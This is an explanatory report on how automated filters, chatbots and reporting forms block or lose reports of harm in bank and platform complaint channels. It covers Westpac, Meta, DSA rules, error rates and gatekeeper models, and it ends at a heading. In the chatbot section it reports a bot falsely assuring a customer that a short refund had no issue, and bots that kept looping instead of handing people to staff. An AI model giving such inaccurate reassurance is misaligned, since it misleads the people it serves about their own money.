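# Automated Filters in Complaint and Reporting Channels: How Reports of Harm Are Blocked or Discarded

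## How a report of harm travels through a complaint channel

Many companies, online platforms and public bodies now place software between the people who send in complaints and warnings and the staff who could act on them. Some of these messages are reports of harm, which tell the organisation that someone has faced, is facing or may face injury, fraud, abuse or danger. The channel is the report's whole route, from submission to decision. A filter is any automated step in the channel that can stop, close, delay or down-rank the report before a person reads it. Chatbots are the most visible filters. According to *Chatbots in consumer finance*, from the US regulator the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the ten largest US commercial banks all used chatbots, and an estimated 37% of the US population had dealt with a bank's chatbot in 2022.

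In an invented example, a woman opens her bank's app on a Saturday evening and types into the chat window: "My mum's carer keeps taking money out of her account. £300 again today." Her mother uses the same bank, but the daughter has no authority over her mother's account and doesn't know its number.

The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *ATM withdrawals left bank in no position to detect financial abuse* (2025) describes a New Zealand case in which a daughter complained that someone had taken $76,000 from her vulnerable father's account at cash machines between December 2022 and August 2023. The ombudsman found that the bank had no grounds for suspicion until 1 August 2023, by which time it knew from her warning that he was vulnerable, and held it liable only for the $700 lost from that date. The bank took seven months to answer her complaint. When a report gets through can therefore determine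 how much the organisation owes, whether or not the report stops the theft.

### Seven steps

The daughter's message has seven steps ahead of it: finding the channel, the form or first message, the chatbot, the classifier, the queue, the decision and its notice, and the appeal.

People who want to report harm can't always find the channel for doing so. *Available but Not Usable* (2026), a study of teenagers' safety settings on four social media platforms, describes a TikTok report control that appears only after a long press. One participant searched for it and gave up ("I don't know how to report it"), while another reached it without trouble. In the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank contributed to loss by failing to have dedicated fraud line* (2024), a scammer with remote access to a customer's phone showed him a fake search result that gave the scammer's own number as the bank's fraud department.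 When the customer rang the real bank, he waited on hold for over an hour because it had no fraud line and no process for putting fraud reports first. The ombudsman thought a priority line would very likely have saved more of his money.

The channel starts checking the sender's identity at the first message. The CFPB quotes a person pursued by a debt collector for a debt they denied owing. The collector's chat kept redirecting them to log in, which they couldn't do without an account. The daughter can log in, but only as herself. Organisations have a reason to be wary of people who report on someone else's behalf. In *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content rulings, Meta explained that it generally doesn't rely on such reports of intimate images because it cannot verify that the person depicted authorised them. The Board's solution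 was to let users name in advance trusted friends or relatives who may report for them.

The report then reaches a chatbot, which may resolve the matter, ask for more information, or hand it to a person. *Customer Service Operations* (2026), a framework for service desks with several levels of help, lists three options after a failed attempt: try again, make a warm transfer, which gives the next person the history, or make a cold transfer, which does not. After a cold transfer, the daughter has to explain about the carer again. If she gives up instead, her conversation still counts towards the bot's containment rate, the share of conversations that end without escalation to a person with the power to act.

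The classifier then sorts what the chatbot has passed on. It might attach a label ("card query", "suspected abuse"), an urgency score, or both. This step, called triage, determines which queue the report waits in. A wrong label can send the daughter's message to the people who reissue lost cards.

A report can be closed simply because it waits too long in the queue. *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (Oversight Board, 2024) describes a user who reported an AI-made nude image of an Indian public figure on Instagram. Meta's system closed the report after nobody reviewed it within 48 hours.

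A report that gets through the queue gets a decision, and the sender should be notified of it, but practice is uneven. In *The consumer journey through the Internal Dispute Resolution process*, O'Shanassy, Compton-Cook and colleagues (2018) surveyed people who had complained to Australian financial firms. Only 45% of those who got an unfavourable outcome also got an explanation. Without an explanation, the daughter can't tell whether a person considered her report and disagreed, or whether nobody opened it.

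The last stage is the appeal, which is useful only if it takes a different path from the original report. In the Instagram case, Meta's system automatically closed the user's appeal too. Meta conceded the error only after the user went to the Oversight Board and the Board took the case. Australia has an outside dispute scheme for financial complaints, but O'Shanassy and colleagues found that only 21% of complainants whose case had overrun the legal time limit had heard from the firm how to use it.

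### Four kinds of loss

A report can fail to reach anyone in four ways: its author never files it, its author abandons it partway, the system sends it to the wrong queue, or the system closes it unread. These failures differ a good deal in the record they leave, which matters to anyone judging a channel from its own statistics.

Organisations have no record of reports that people never file, so estimates have to come from asking the public. In the Australian survey, about 3.2 million adults had considered complaining to a financial firm in the previous year, and only 1.5 million did. Of those who held back, 47% thought a complaint would make no difference, and uncertainty about the process put off 38%. These are self-reports from an online sample, and they cover fees and poor service as well as serious harm. ASIC (2018), Australia's financial regulator, which commissioned the survey, found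 that 408,000 of the people who did not complain had expressed dissatisfaction to the firm, but the firm had not acted on it as a complaint. Presumably many of them believed that they had reported.

Abandoned reports leave partial records, such as a session log or a half-filled form. *AI Revolution on Chat Bot* (2024), an experiment with customer support bots, recorded 3,296 sessions over five months. Users engaged with the bot in 1,413 of them, and 165 of those led to escalation. In the other 1,883, some visitors had clicked on the wrong page, and others had dropped out by refreshing the page during an automatic login that took up to 30 seconds. The log doesn't distinguish accidental visitors from people with something urgent to say. People also leave later in the process. Of the Australian complainants, 18% withdrew before any conclusion, most commonly because they had chased the firm and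 still had no outcome.

A report sent to the wrong queue is fully recorded, but the people responsible for it don't look there. The best-documented example does not involve artificial intelligence. Westpac, an Australian bank, had an online form for customers who could no longer meet their loan repayments, including people facing serious illness or family violence. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Westpac Banking Corporation* (McEvoy, 2026), the court found that at least 1,013 of these forms either never reached the team that handled them or went through improperly or not at all. In 277 cases, the bank sent its written decision after the legal deadline or never sent one. The deadline was 21 days where the bank needed no further information.

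The forms had to pass from one database to a shared drive and then to other systems. Network faults and batch errors stopped some transfers, and formatting problems kept other forms from loading. The website also accepted applications without a valid account number, but the systems transferred these no further. This would have happened to the invented daughter's application, because she doesn't know her mother's number. A reconciliation report listed missing applications, but staff failed to raise them with the right teams. Between September 2017 and January 2022 Westpac received 16 complaints about unanswered forms, and it investigated the problem properly only after a customer rang to ask about an application. Meanwhile, it had passed some of the affected customers to debt collectors.

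The lost forms were such a small share of applications that the failure hardly shows in an average. Westpac (2023) put its hardship applications between 2015 and 2022 at about 630,000, so the lost forms were roughly one in 600. The true rate for the online form may well have been higher, because the bank's total isn't limited to online forms and the court's count runs slightly later.

Closing a report unread leaves the clearest trace of the four, typically a case number, a time and a status. But the status may look the same as that of a report a reviewer rejected, and outsiders seldom see either. One large loss became public through a leak. Jeff Horwitz reported for Reuters in November 2025 (in a series reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*) that Meta's safety staff had estimated in 2023 that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week of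 fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96%. That figure combines reports closed unread with reports wrongly rejected, so it can't be taken as a rate for either.

Record-keeping rules help only partly. According to ASIC, Australian financial firms have had to record every complaint they receive through their internal process since October 2021. However, a message that a chatbot doesn't recognise as a complaint may not enter that record. In the European Union, platforms must handle reports from organisations called "trusted flaggers" first, but even these organisations' work is poorly reflected in the platforms' published records of decisions, according to *There is literally zero funding* (2026).

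### How a filter sorts a message

The oldest method is a fixed rule. Someone at the bank writes a list of words or a tree of menu options, and a match triggers a set response. Rules cost little and are easy to inspect, but they fail on wording that their author didn't foresee. The CFPB warns that a chatbot may recognise a dispute only if the customer uses specific words or syntax. A list containing only "fraud", "stolen" and "unauthorised" would miss the daughter's message.

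A classifier is trained on past messages that people have labelled. Training adjusts the program until it can use the patterns of words in a message to score, say from 0 to 1, how closely the message resembles earlier reports of abuse. The bank then sets a threshold, and a message that scores above it goes to a person. If the daughter's message scores 0.62, it reaches a person at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. The right threshold depends on how serious it is to miss a report of abuse compared with sending a person an unrelated message.

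A large language model can work from written instructions without special training on the bank's own cases. It reads the whole message and can produce a label, a follow-up question or a decision. This method is the most likely to connect "mum's carer" with financial abuse when no keyword is present. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent of this kind that questions and routes customers. The agent classified cases up to 30.6% more accurately than the older system, and precision and recall for its handoffs both exceeded 90%. The accuracy gain was measured on synthetic scenarios and hasn't yet been tested on frightened people typing badly.

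*Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) compared trained classifiers with language models given zero, four or twelve worked examples. The reliability of agreement between two models varied by category, and the paper advises against treating agreement as a general reason to skip human review.

### The vocabulary of errors

As an invented example, suppose the bank receives 10,000 messages and 100 of them are real reports of harm, so the base rate is 1%. "Positive" means only that the filter passed the message to a person.

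| | Filter passes it to a person | Filter closes it or ranks it too low to be read |
|---|---|---|
| Real report of harm (100) | True positive: 90 | False negative, or missed report: 10 |
| Anything else (9,900) | False positive: 495 | True negative: 9,405 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real reports that get through, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of other messages that the filter correctly holds back, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. Even with these rates, only 90 of the 585 messages that staff receive are real reports, a share of about 15%, which is called the precision. Precision is low because the base rate is low: real reports are so rare that the 495 other messages wrongly let through far outnumber them. Overall accuracy is a misleading guide because this filter is right about 95% of the time, while one that discarded every message would be right 99%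 of the time.

Real systems can do much worse on the cases that matter most. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026) tested models on reports of software faults, a similar sorting problem. A fine-tuned Llama 3 missed 64% of the "Critical" reports, CodeBERT 53% and Qwen 2.5 31%. These are older models, and newer ones may do better. Most of the missed reports were rated just one level lower, so a reviewer who read everything Llama 3 rated "Major" or above would catch 95% of the critical reports. That reviewer would have to read 57% of all reports in the balanced test set, or about 74% with the wider pool's mix of classes. The paper recommends using the models as a second opinion and advises against using them as a gate.

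### Filtering, moderation and help for staff

People arguing about automation in this area often confuse three different jobs. Filtering acts on the report itself, while moderation acts on what was reported, such as a post or an account. Assistance gives staff material such as a translation or a list of key phrases, and leaves the decision to them.

The Oversight Board's 2024 decision includes examples of both moderation and filtering. Meta's system removed an explicit image of an American public figure because it matched one the company had already banned, which is moderation. It also closed the report about the Indian public figure because nobody had looked at it in time, which is filtering. A platform can be excellent at one and poor at the other. *Uses of Automated Systems*, a chapter by the Trust & Safety Professional Association, gives YouTube's figure for spring 2021, when automated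 flagging led to over 94% of video removals. That figure doesn't measure what happened to the reports users sent in. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025) points out that user reports remain the main way to bring abuse to light in private spaces, where automated detection cannot reach.

A tool meant to help reviewers becomes a filter if a person is no longer certain to see every report eventually, and this can happen more easily than its designers may intend. TSPA lists merging duplicate reports and ranking reports by probability and severity among the ways to make reviewers more efficient. Both are sensible, but if the software merges two reports that only look alike, the second victim's details may never reach a reviewer, and if reports expire after 48 hours, ranking a report low effectively closes it.

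### Barriers by design, by error and by shortage

The trade term for keeping contacts away from staff is deflection, which covers both answering people's questions and wearing them down. A channel built to discourage complaints can look the same from the outside as one that is broken. The CFPB writes that replacing people with technology "may also be an intentional choice" by firms that want to grow revenue or minimise write-offs, but it doesn't show that any named bank did so for those reasons. Similarly, *Available but Not Usable* documents how TikTok's hidden control affected users, but their difficulty doesn't show why the company designed it that way.

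For Westpac, the evidence points to error. The bank blamed a technology failure, while ASIC blamed "chronic underfunding" of ageing systems. The court's summary of the case describes the breaches as grossly negligent, which is a serious finding but not a finding of intent. The penalty was A$26 million.

Meta's case is harder to classify. The documents that Horwitz saw describe layoffs and underinvestment, which suggests shortage. They also include a goal of dismissing no more than 75% of valid scam reports in future, down from 96%. Meta's spokesman said that the documents gave a selective view and that the company had since substantially expanded its staff working on scam advertising. Nothing in the reporting shows that anyone built the channel to deter users. But "error" doesn't describe the case very well either, because the reporting shows that the company knew it was dismissing most valid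 reports and set a target that allowed this to continue.

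## The reporting form and its categories

A form can stop a report from getting through before any software scores it. The sender has to find the form, log in, pick a category and fill in the required fields, and can fail at any of these steps.

### How a form filters

A long reporting process loses reports even when every step is easy. If, hypothetically, 5% of people gave up at each click, 90% would remain after two clicks, 57% after eleven, and 36% after twenty. EU users needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach the form for reporting illegal content on Meta's Facebook and Instagram before the company agreed to shorten the route, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*.

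Requiring a login to report discourages false reports and saves the sender some typing, but it prevents anyone without an account from reporting. *Reporting Revenge Porn* (De Angeli, Falduti and colleagues, 2021) points out that a victim may learn that the abuse is on a platform she doesn't use.

In their study, a legal expert examined 45 platforms, including some niche sites devoted to sharing such images, and found that only 24 let a victim report a specific picture or video. Of those 24, seven had a category for intimate images shared without consent, nine had only general labels, such as "Pornography/Nudity", and eight relied on a free-text box. General labels are a problem because 34 of the 45 platforms permitted pornography. A reviewer on such a site who receives a report marked "pornography" may see nothing to remove, because the label doesn't show that the person in the picture never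 agreed. Free text avoids that problem, but the victim then has to write an account of the crime, which De Angeli and colleagues think can be daunting without support.

The daughter in the invented bank example could have the same problem. Suppose the bank's web form offers "Lost or stolen card", "Payment I don't recognise" and "Complaint about our service". She picks the second because it sounds closest. Her report goes to the disputed-payments team, who can open only the account of the person reporting. They find nothing odd on it and close the case in line with their own rules, so an audit of the team would find no error. The team that could put a watch on her mother's account never receives the report.

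Real forms can be much harder. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reproduces Facebook's form for reporting illegal content in Germany. The form opens with a suggestion that the user may want to consult a lawyer. The user then chooses a country and a type of legal issue: intellectual property, defamation, privacy, or a law "not mentioned above". The last choice opens a list of 22 provisions of German law, from treasonous forgery to disparaging the memory of the dead, followed by "Something else". The list includes defamation, although it was already one of the issue types. Fraud has no entry, so a person reporting a scam must pick "Something else" or guess at "Forgery of data intended to provide proof".

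### What Article 16 requires

Facebook has to offer a reporting form under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law for online platforms. The article covers hosting services in general as well as the largest platforms, and it requires a reporting mechanism that is easy to access and user-friendly. A notice has four elements:

- a sufficiently substantiated explanation of why the content is illegal
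- the content's web address
- the sender's name and email address, which the article waives for suspected child sexual abuse offences
- a statement that the sender is acting in good faith

The address lets a reviewer find the post, the explanation gives them something to judge, and the name and statement make malicious reports a little riskier to send. Platforms also have a legal interest in precise notices, because a notice can count as giving them knowledge of the content.

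The explanation is the hard part for most people. "Illegal" in the DSA means contrary to EU law or the law of any member state, and few users know much about either. But the article requires reasons, not a citation to a statute. A company can collect those reasons through a list of criminal provisions or in some other way.

Article 16 also requires platforms that use automated means to process or decide on notices to disclose this when they notify the sender of the decision. The sender therefore learns about the software only after the decision has been made. ADL's *Automated Moderation Usage Indicator*, a design guideline from the US anti-hate organisation, recommends telling people before they submit a report whether software, a person or both will review it, and in what order. ADL sees a risk that this detail might tempt some users to spam the system. Telling people also has a practical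 benefit, since those who know that software will review their report first might put the plain facts at the top.

### The Commission's case against Meta

The European Commission enforces the DSA against the largest platforms. On 24 October 2025 it announced its preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram had failed to give users simple ways to report illegal content (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). According to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, the Commission objected to unnecessary steps, additional demands on users and "dark patterns", interface designs that mislead people or wear them down. EUbusiness reports that the Commission described the effect as "confusing and dissuading".

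Meta denied a breach. It said it had changed its reporting options, appeals and data-access tools since the DSA took effect and was confident the changes met the law, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană acuză platformele Facebook și Instagram că au încălcat legislația UE*.

The dispute over the form ended on 30 November 2026, when the Commission made Meta's commitments legally binding. Users will be able to reach the form in two clicks. They will choose from common categories, such as fraud, scams and illegal goods, and will no longer have to supply a legal explanation. Meta will fill in the name and web address for signed-in users. It will also separate reports of illegal content from reports of breaches of its own rules, and remove what the Commission called "emotionally manipulative language", including the prompts about lawyers. CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting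 illicit posts easier* quotes a Meta spokesperson who welcomed the decision and said the changes "make it simpler for users in the EU to submit reports".

These commitments closely address the complaint, but the two clicks only take the user to the form, and completing it will take more. Meta has four months to comply, until the end of March 2027, so it is too early to know whether more reports will get through. Because the case ended in commitments, other platforms have an example to follow but no final ruling on whether the old form broke the law. AliExpress, the online marketplace, had already accepted binding commitments on its reporting mechanism in June 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress' commitments under the Digital Services Act binding* (2025).

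Three days after the Meta decision, the Commission issued new preliminary findings on scam advertising, including that users who spotted scam ads lacked adequate tools to flag them, according to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads on Facebook* (2026). Meta's spokesman rejected the findings and said the company had removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. By that count, Meta removed roughly 13 million ads only after a report. That figure doesn't include reports that Meta rejected.

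### What nine designers found

Professional designers had found many of the same faults ten months before the Commission's first findings. *Prototyping Compliance* (Sekwenz, Simons and Wundsam, 2025) describes a 90-minute workshop in December 2024 in which nine designers worked through mock-up screens modelled on Facebook's reporting interface. Their tasks were to report an illegal product offer and hate speech against LGBTQ+ people. Each designer played either Bob, a worried father, or Maria, a lawyer at one of the EU's trusted flaggers. They judged the screens against a standard list of usability principles and sorted the faults into major and minor.

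Several people found the reporting option "hidden" or "buried", especially on a phone. They were unsure what categories such as "hate crime" covered, and they saw forms that asked for a specific statute as a further barrier. They also wanted confirmation and some sign of progress, which they didn't get. One said the system seemed to be "talking to a lawyer, not a person who's just been harmed". The interface didn't suit Maria, the lawyer, either. She needed to send reports in bulk and track what became of them, but she had to go through the same screens as Bob.

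Nine people and a set of mock-ups can't show how often real reports fail. None of the nine was more than somewhat familiar with the DSA, so their views on what it requires are weak evidence. But they design interfaces for a living, so if they couldn't tell which category to choose, a frightened user is unlikely to do better.

### An assistant that helps the reporter choose

Under Meta's commitments, users no longer have to provide the legal explanation. In a 2026 experiment, Sekwenz and colleagues tested a different remedy, keeping the legal categories and giving people a language-model assistant.

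The study used an online panel in Germany and kept 450 of 489 participants, after excluding people who had technical problems or reported harmless posts. Each participant saw a simulated feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal. The illegal posts showed banned symbols, incited crime, incited hatred or offered drugs for sale. To report a post on the interface, which was modelled on Facebook's, participants had to choose a legal category, explain their reasons and recommend an action. Posts offering drugs belonged under "Something else".

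The researchers split the participants into three groups of 150. One group had no help. Another saw a single suggested category, already highlighted, with a short rationale. The third saw arguments for and against several categories, with none selected in advance.

Both assisted groups got correct help with one illegal post and wrong help with the other. The researchers deliberately introduced three kinds of error. For a post inciting hatred, a "near miss" would point to incitement to crime, an "overbroad" error to insult, and an "out-of-scope" error to forging data. The third group was pointed to the same wrong category as the second, but by being given stronger arguments for it.

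| | Single suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct category when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct category when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median decision time when the AI was right | 3 min 24 s | 3 min 56 s |

The 28-point gap under wrong advice is large and unlikely to be chance. Wrong advice did the most damage when it was nearly right, presumably because a plausible wrong answer is hard to spot, and the arguments helped most in those cases. When people who saw the arguments still chose the wrong provision, their choice tended to be closer to the right one. The gap of about five points under correct advice could be chance, but the test did not establish that the two designs were equally accurate. The extra half-minute was just inside the usual limit for statistical significance on one test and just outside it on another.

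Choosing a better category didn't lead people to write better reasons. Two trained coders rated the explanations and found no reliable difference among the three groups. The paper's results don't support the claim in its abstract that the single suggestion can make explanations worse. People didn't ask for milder action either. After an overbroad error, 92% of those who saw arguments wanted a severe measure such as removal, compared with 82% of those who saw a single suggestion, though the difference may be due to chance. Almost nobody used the option for routing a report out of scope, which the paper attributes to the measurement or the interface.

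The experiment gives no accuracy figure for people who had no help, so it can't show that either assistant design beats an ordinary form. It also included a workload questionnaire, but no results from it are reported, so decision time is the only evidence of effort. The participants were paid, with a bonus for choosing correctly, and weren't reporting anything that had happened to them.

If the percentages in the table are taken at face value, the single suggestion produces more correct categories than the arguments only when the assistant is right more than about 86% of the time. An operator would therefore need to know its assistant's accuracy on real reports before choosing a design. The threshold would also shift with the kind of errors the assistant makes.

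### Forms under the Take It Down Act

In the US, the Take It Down Act covers one kind of harm, intimate images shared without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to offer a clear and accessible way to report these images. They must also remove verified images within 48 hours of the report and remove identical copies.

Indicator, a news outlet, checked 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May 2026, looking for ways to report AI-generated intimate images. It found some way to report them on every one except Apple. The App Store had a "pornography" option for logged-in users, but no category for these images.

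The reporting routes were often hard to find. For five of the 16, including Apple, Indicator found no link that worked without logging in, though two of the five said they would open a web route on 19 May. On Bluesky, users had to log in and choose "Adult content" before "Adult deepfake content" appeared. Tinder put the option under "I have a safety or privacy concern". Indicator tried three branches of Snap's in-app menu without finding a deepfake option. TikTok and YouTube had web forms, but Indicator found no dedicated option in their apps. A small note at the bottom of Instagram's menu led to a form outside the app. Search engines don't reliably lead users to the official forms either. Rachel Keels, a master's student at Cornell Tech, found that advertisements for paid removal services can push those forms down the results.

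When the law came in, nearly every platform had a form, but the forms varied widely in quality. Indicator's check located the forms but provides little evidence about what happens to a report after submission. In 2024, researchers who tested X's reporting mechanism found that the platform didn't remove the deepfake nudes they had flagged.

An easy form can also be misused, particularly when the law strongly encourages removal. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the short deadline, the threat of large fines and the immunity for wrongful removals made in good faith encourage platforms to take down whatever someone reports. She worries that people will use the forms against trans people, sex workers whose images are consensual, and political speech. This risk is a reason to ask the reporter for some detail and have a person check it, but not to hide the form.

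### Choosing the fields

Structured fields are popular for good reasons. A category sends the report to a queue at once, lets the organisation handle urgent kinds of harm first, and produces counts that staff can act on. But categories work only for harms their author thought of. A short list in everyday words is safer for the public. It moves the legal classification to staff, which adds to their work, but they have more training than the public. A long list of statutes makes sense for trusted flaggers, who know the law and could use a separate route with bulk submission.

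The form should include a free-text box whichever category the sender picks. A sender who picks the wrong category can still describe what happened, and a reviewer who reads "my mum's carer" under "Payment I don't recognise" can move the report. Someone has to read the text, though, or the organisation has to trust a classifier to do it. Reports under "Something else" also have to be read, so that category needs its own team. If many reports arrive there, the list is probably missing a category.

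An assistant that proposes categories may help, but highlighting one answer is risky when the likely errors are categories close to the right one. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest showing the arguments only in uncertain cases, for instance when the model's confidence is low or the user disagrees with it, so that most people don't have to spend extra time on them. To improve the written reasons, they suggest prompts that point out what is missing and leave the wording to the user.

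A field should be required only if the information is worth losing reports from people who can't provide it. A web address is the quickest way to find a public post, but intimate images often circulate in private groups and disappearing messages that the victim can't open, so the form should also accept a screenshot or a description. Contact details allow follow-up questions and deter misuse, but making them optional lets people report even if they are afraid to give their name. An optional field must also be optional in every system behind the form. Westpac's hardship form let customers leave out their account number, but at least one system behind it required the number.

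## Chatbots placed before human staff

*Operational Strategies for Customer Service*, by Dada, Hathaway and Kagan, reports that in September 2023 research assistants found a chatbot within three clicks of the home page at a quarter of the 100 largest US companies, including seven of the ten retailers. The share is probably higher now. A chatbot avoids some of the faults of a form. It can ask the sender what she means, so she doesn't have to choose between 22 provisions of German law. But it can also close a report of harm without any person having read it.

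### How the conversation runs

The bot first assigns the message an intent, a category for what the person wants, such as "refund" or "lost card", which determines what happens next. Some systems also use the company's records about the customer. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, that infers the issue from the customer's orders and earlier chats. This makes sense for late parcels, but it could mislead a bank's bot in the case of the invented daughter, because her own account shows nothing wrong.

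Next the bot attempts an answer, usually from help pages or a set procedure. A wrong answer can do more damage than no answer if it sounds final. In an example chat from Wang and colleagues, a customer paid 653 for a product but was refunded only 598. The bot replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. The customer kept asking until a worker took over, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and paid the rest. A less persistent customer might have believed the bot, whether or not the company was liable for what it said.

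If the answer doesn't help, the bot can try again or transfer the person, or the conversation can end. If a chat just stops, its log looks much the same whether the person got what she needed or gave up.

### What triggers an escalation

Chatbots commonly transfer a person to human staff when the person asks, the bot fails several times, the software detects distress, or the person raises a listed topic such as fraud or danger.

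Asking directly for a person works only if the bot treats the request as an instruction. Resolver's *Artificial Incompetence* (2026), a collection of stories sent to a UK consumer complaints service, includes a man whose courier had recorded a delivery attempt that never happened. The courier's chatbot kept repeating that it would transfer him if his query turned out to need a member of the team. He got through by writing as if the bot had already decided to transfer him. Another contributor presses a few buttons and talks nonsense until the phone system stops trying to handle the call. People sent in these stories because something had gone wrong, so the collection can't show how often such problems occur, but it does show that knowing a trick can matter more than having a serious problem. A request can also fail because nobody is on duty, which is quite likely on the daughter's Saturday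 evening.

Counting failed attempts works only if the bot can detect them. One of Resolver's contributors kept answering "none of these" to eBay's chatbot, which kept showing her the same list, and she gave up after four rounds. A bot that always produces some answer may never register a failure. The number of failed attempts allowed also matters, because some people leave after each one, as they do at each extra click in a form.

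Software tries to detect distress by looking for signs of frustration in the wording. Taobao's system checks continuously for anger and for doubts about the service. Frustration is a poor guide to harm, because a customer raging about a voucher would score higher than the daughter, whose message is calm and short. Wang and colleagues also found that these alerts tended to come late in a chat, when the customer was already very unhappy.

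For reports of harm, the best trigger for a transfer to staff is a list of topics, because it depends on what happened to the person rather than on their mood or persistence. But the bot has to recognise the topic in the person's own words and transfer them to the right team. Resolver describes the case of Pete, who had given his card details to a scammer. He spent 25 minutes reaching a person at the shop the scammer had impersonated and about 45 minutes reaching one at Action Fraud, the UK's fraud reporting service. At his bank, he went through several automated loops before reaching an agent, who said she didn't deal with this and transferred him to another agent, who sorted it out. Pete suggested that companies' help pages should explain what to say to reach the right place. That would let some impatient customers jump the queue, but this seems acceptable for the sake of people reporting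 fraud in progress.

### The gatekeeper model

*Customer Service Operations*, the later version of the paper by Maqbool Dada, Brett Hathaway and Evgeny Kagan, uses a mathematical model to explain why a company would let its bot keep trying when a person could take over. In the model, a "gatekeeper" is a first-line agent, human or software, who tries to solve each request and passes the hard ones to an expert. The gatekeeper has an ordered list of possible solutions. Each takes a certain time and has a certain chance of working, given that the earlier ones failed. After each failure, the gatekeeper either tries the next solution or transfers the customer, warm or cold.

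For a human gatekeeper, a warm transfer has a cost and a benefit. It saves the expert time, because the customer doesn't have to start again. But the gatekeeper has to wait for an expert to come free and then explain the case, and can't serve anyone else meanwhile. The model has no waiting room in its basic form, so a new customer who arrives during the handover leaves. A cold transfer is the cheaper choice when

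R × (h − 1 + w + n) ≥ s

where R is the desk's profit per period, h is the number of periods a warm handover takes, w is the expected wait for an expert (zero if one is free), n is the expected wait for another customer if one is already there and would be lost (zero if nobody is there), and s is what the warm transfer saves in expert costs.

In an invented example, R is 2, h is 3 and s is 10. On average, a busy expert becomes free after 2 periods and a new customer arrives every 4 periods. With nobody new at the desk, a warm transfer costs 4 if an expert is free and 8 if not. Both are less than 10, so the gatekeeper should make a warm transfer. With a new customer at the desk, those costs rise to 12 and 16. Both are more than 10, so the gatekeeper should send the current customer to the expert's queue instead. Whether a customer has to tell her story twice therefore depends on whether another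 customer has arrived, regardless of how serious her story is.

A chatbot's time costs almost nothing, which changes the calculation. In the model, the chatbot uses every attempt it is allowed before transferring anyone, and it can only make a cold transfer, without passing on the conversation so far. The paper bases that limit on industry practice around 2023. The limit is hardly a technical necessity now, since software can pass on a transcript, and on Taobao the worker took over inside the same chat.

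A more serious problem for reports of harm is that the model assumes nobody leaves halfway. Customers may decline to use a service desk they expect to be tiresome, but once admitted they stay until their problem is solved. The model therefore omits the reports that a real channel can lose when people give up during an extra attempt by the bot. A company that tuned its bot on this model would set the number of attempts too high for the people it most needs to hear from.

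Dada and his co-authors also calculated the most profitable success rate for a company's bot. Across 12 invented combinations of wages and training costs, it ranged from 90% down to zero, meaning no bot at all. In one middling case it was 29%. A company can therefore profit from a bot that fails about seven times in ten, without any wish to frustrate people, because improving the bot would cost more than the expert time it would save.

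The same case also provides the best argument for using a bot. Without a bot, the company's most profitable setup was three human gatekeepers who transferred every customer cold after one failed attempt, which earned 1.70 per period. Adding a bot raised the profit to 2.40. Profit rose again to 2.70 when the human gatekeepers also saw every case through to the end, because better service attracted more customers. The numbers are illustrative, but it is plausible that staff can spend longer on harder requests when a bot takes the easy ones, provided the company uses the saved time that way.

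### What people make of transfers

The earlier version of the paper includes a July 2023 survey of 202 people in the US. Dada and colleagues asked them to imagine a phone agent who couldn't fix their wifi or phone plan and had to pass them to an expert. In a warm transfer, the agent stayed on the line to explain the problem. About 72% preferred the warm transfer, although they were told it might involve some waiting. Average satisfaction was 3.80 out of 5 for warm transfers and 2.53 for cold ones. These averages include guesses, because 31% of respondents had never had a warm transfer and 10% had never had a cold one.

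The scenario involved a human agent and a broken connection, so the survey doesn't measure how people feel about a chatbot handing over a transcript. Someone reporting abuse might care more about not repeating herself than someone with a connection problem, though she might also want to choose who sees what she wrote. A well-designed chatbot could show her the summary before sending it.

In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) studied whether people would use a chatbot, and asked 400 people about a recent contact with customer service. Between 77% and 79% of those who had used a chatbot waited under a minute, compared with 24% to 33% of those who had dealt with a person. But chatbots solved the problem in only 34% to 42% of cases, compared with 79% to 87% for live agents. These figures rely on people's memories. People may well also take easier problems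 to chatbots, which would make the true gap in ability wider.

The authors then ran experiments in which people chose between two queues and actually had to wait. One led to an agent who always solved the request. The other led immediately to a bot that failed with a known probability, and anyone it failed then had to wait for the agent. Suppose the bot takes 3 minutes and fails 60% of the time, and each failure means a further 10-minute wait. The expected time is 3 + 0.6 × 10 = 9 minutes, compared with a certain 10 minutes in the other queue. Participants used the bot less than they would have if they had simply chosen the shorter expected time. They disliked both the uncertainty and being transferred, a combination the authors call gatekeeper aversion.

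The researchers found no aversion to the bot when the two queues worked identically and only the labels differed. Knowing that the gatekeeper was a bot put people off further only when waits were long. A later version of the study, *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, also reports that people used the bot less when the stakes were higher. This suggests that people with serious problems may be the ones who most want to go straight to a person, but the stakes in these experiments were minutes of waiting, so applying the finding to fraud or violence is a guess.

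Telling people the average total wait in each queue increased use of the bot. When waits were short, more people chose a bot that told them when it couldn't handle a request than one that always offered a solution, right or wrong. Moving people up the queue after the bot fails them also helps. In the example, cutting their wait from 10 minutes to 5 reduces the expected time from 9 minutes to 6. This is especially useful for reports of harm, because the people the bot fails include most of those with unusual problems.

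### Alibaba's experiment

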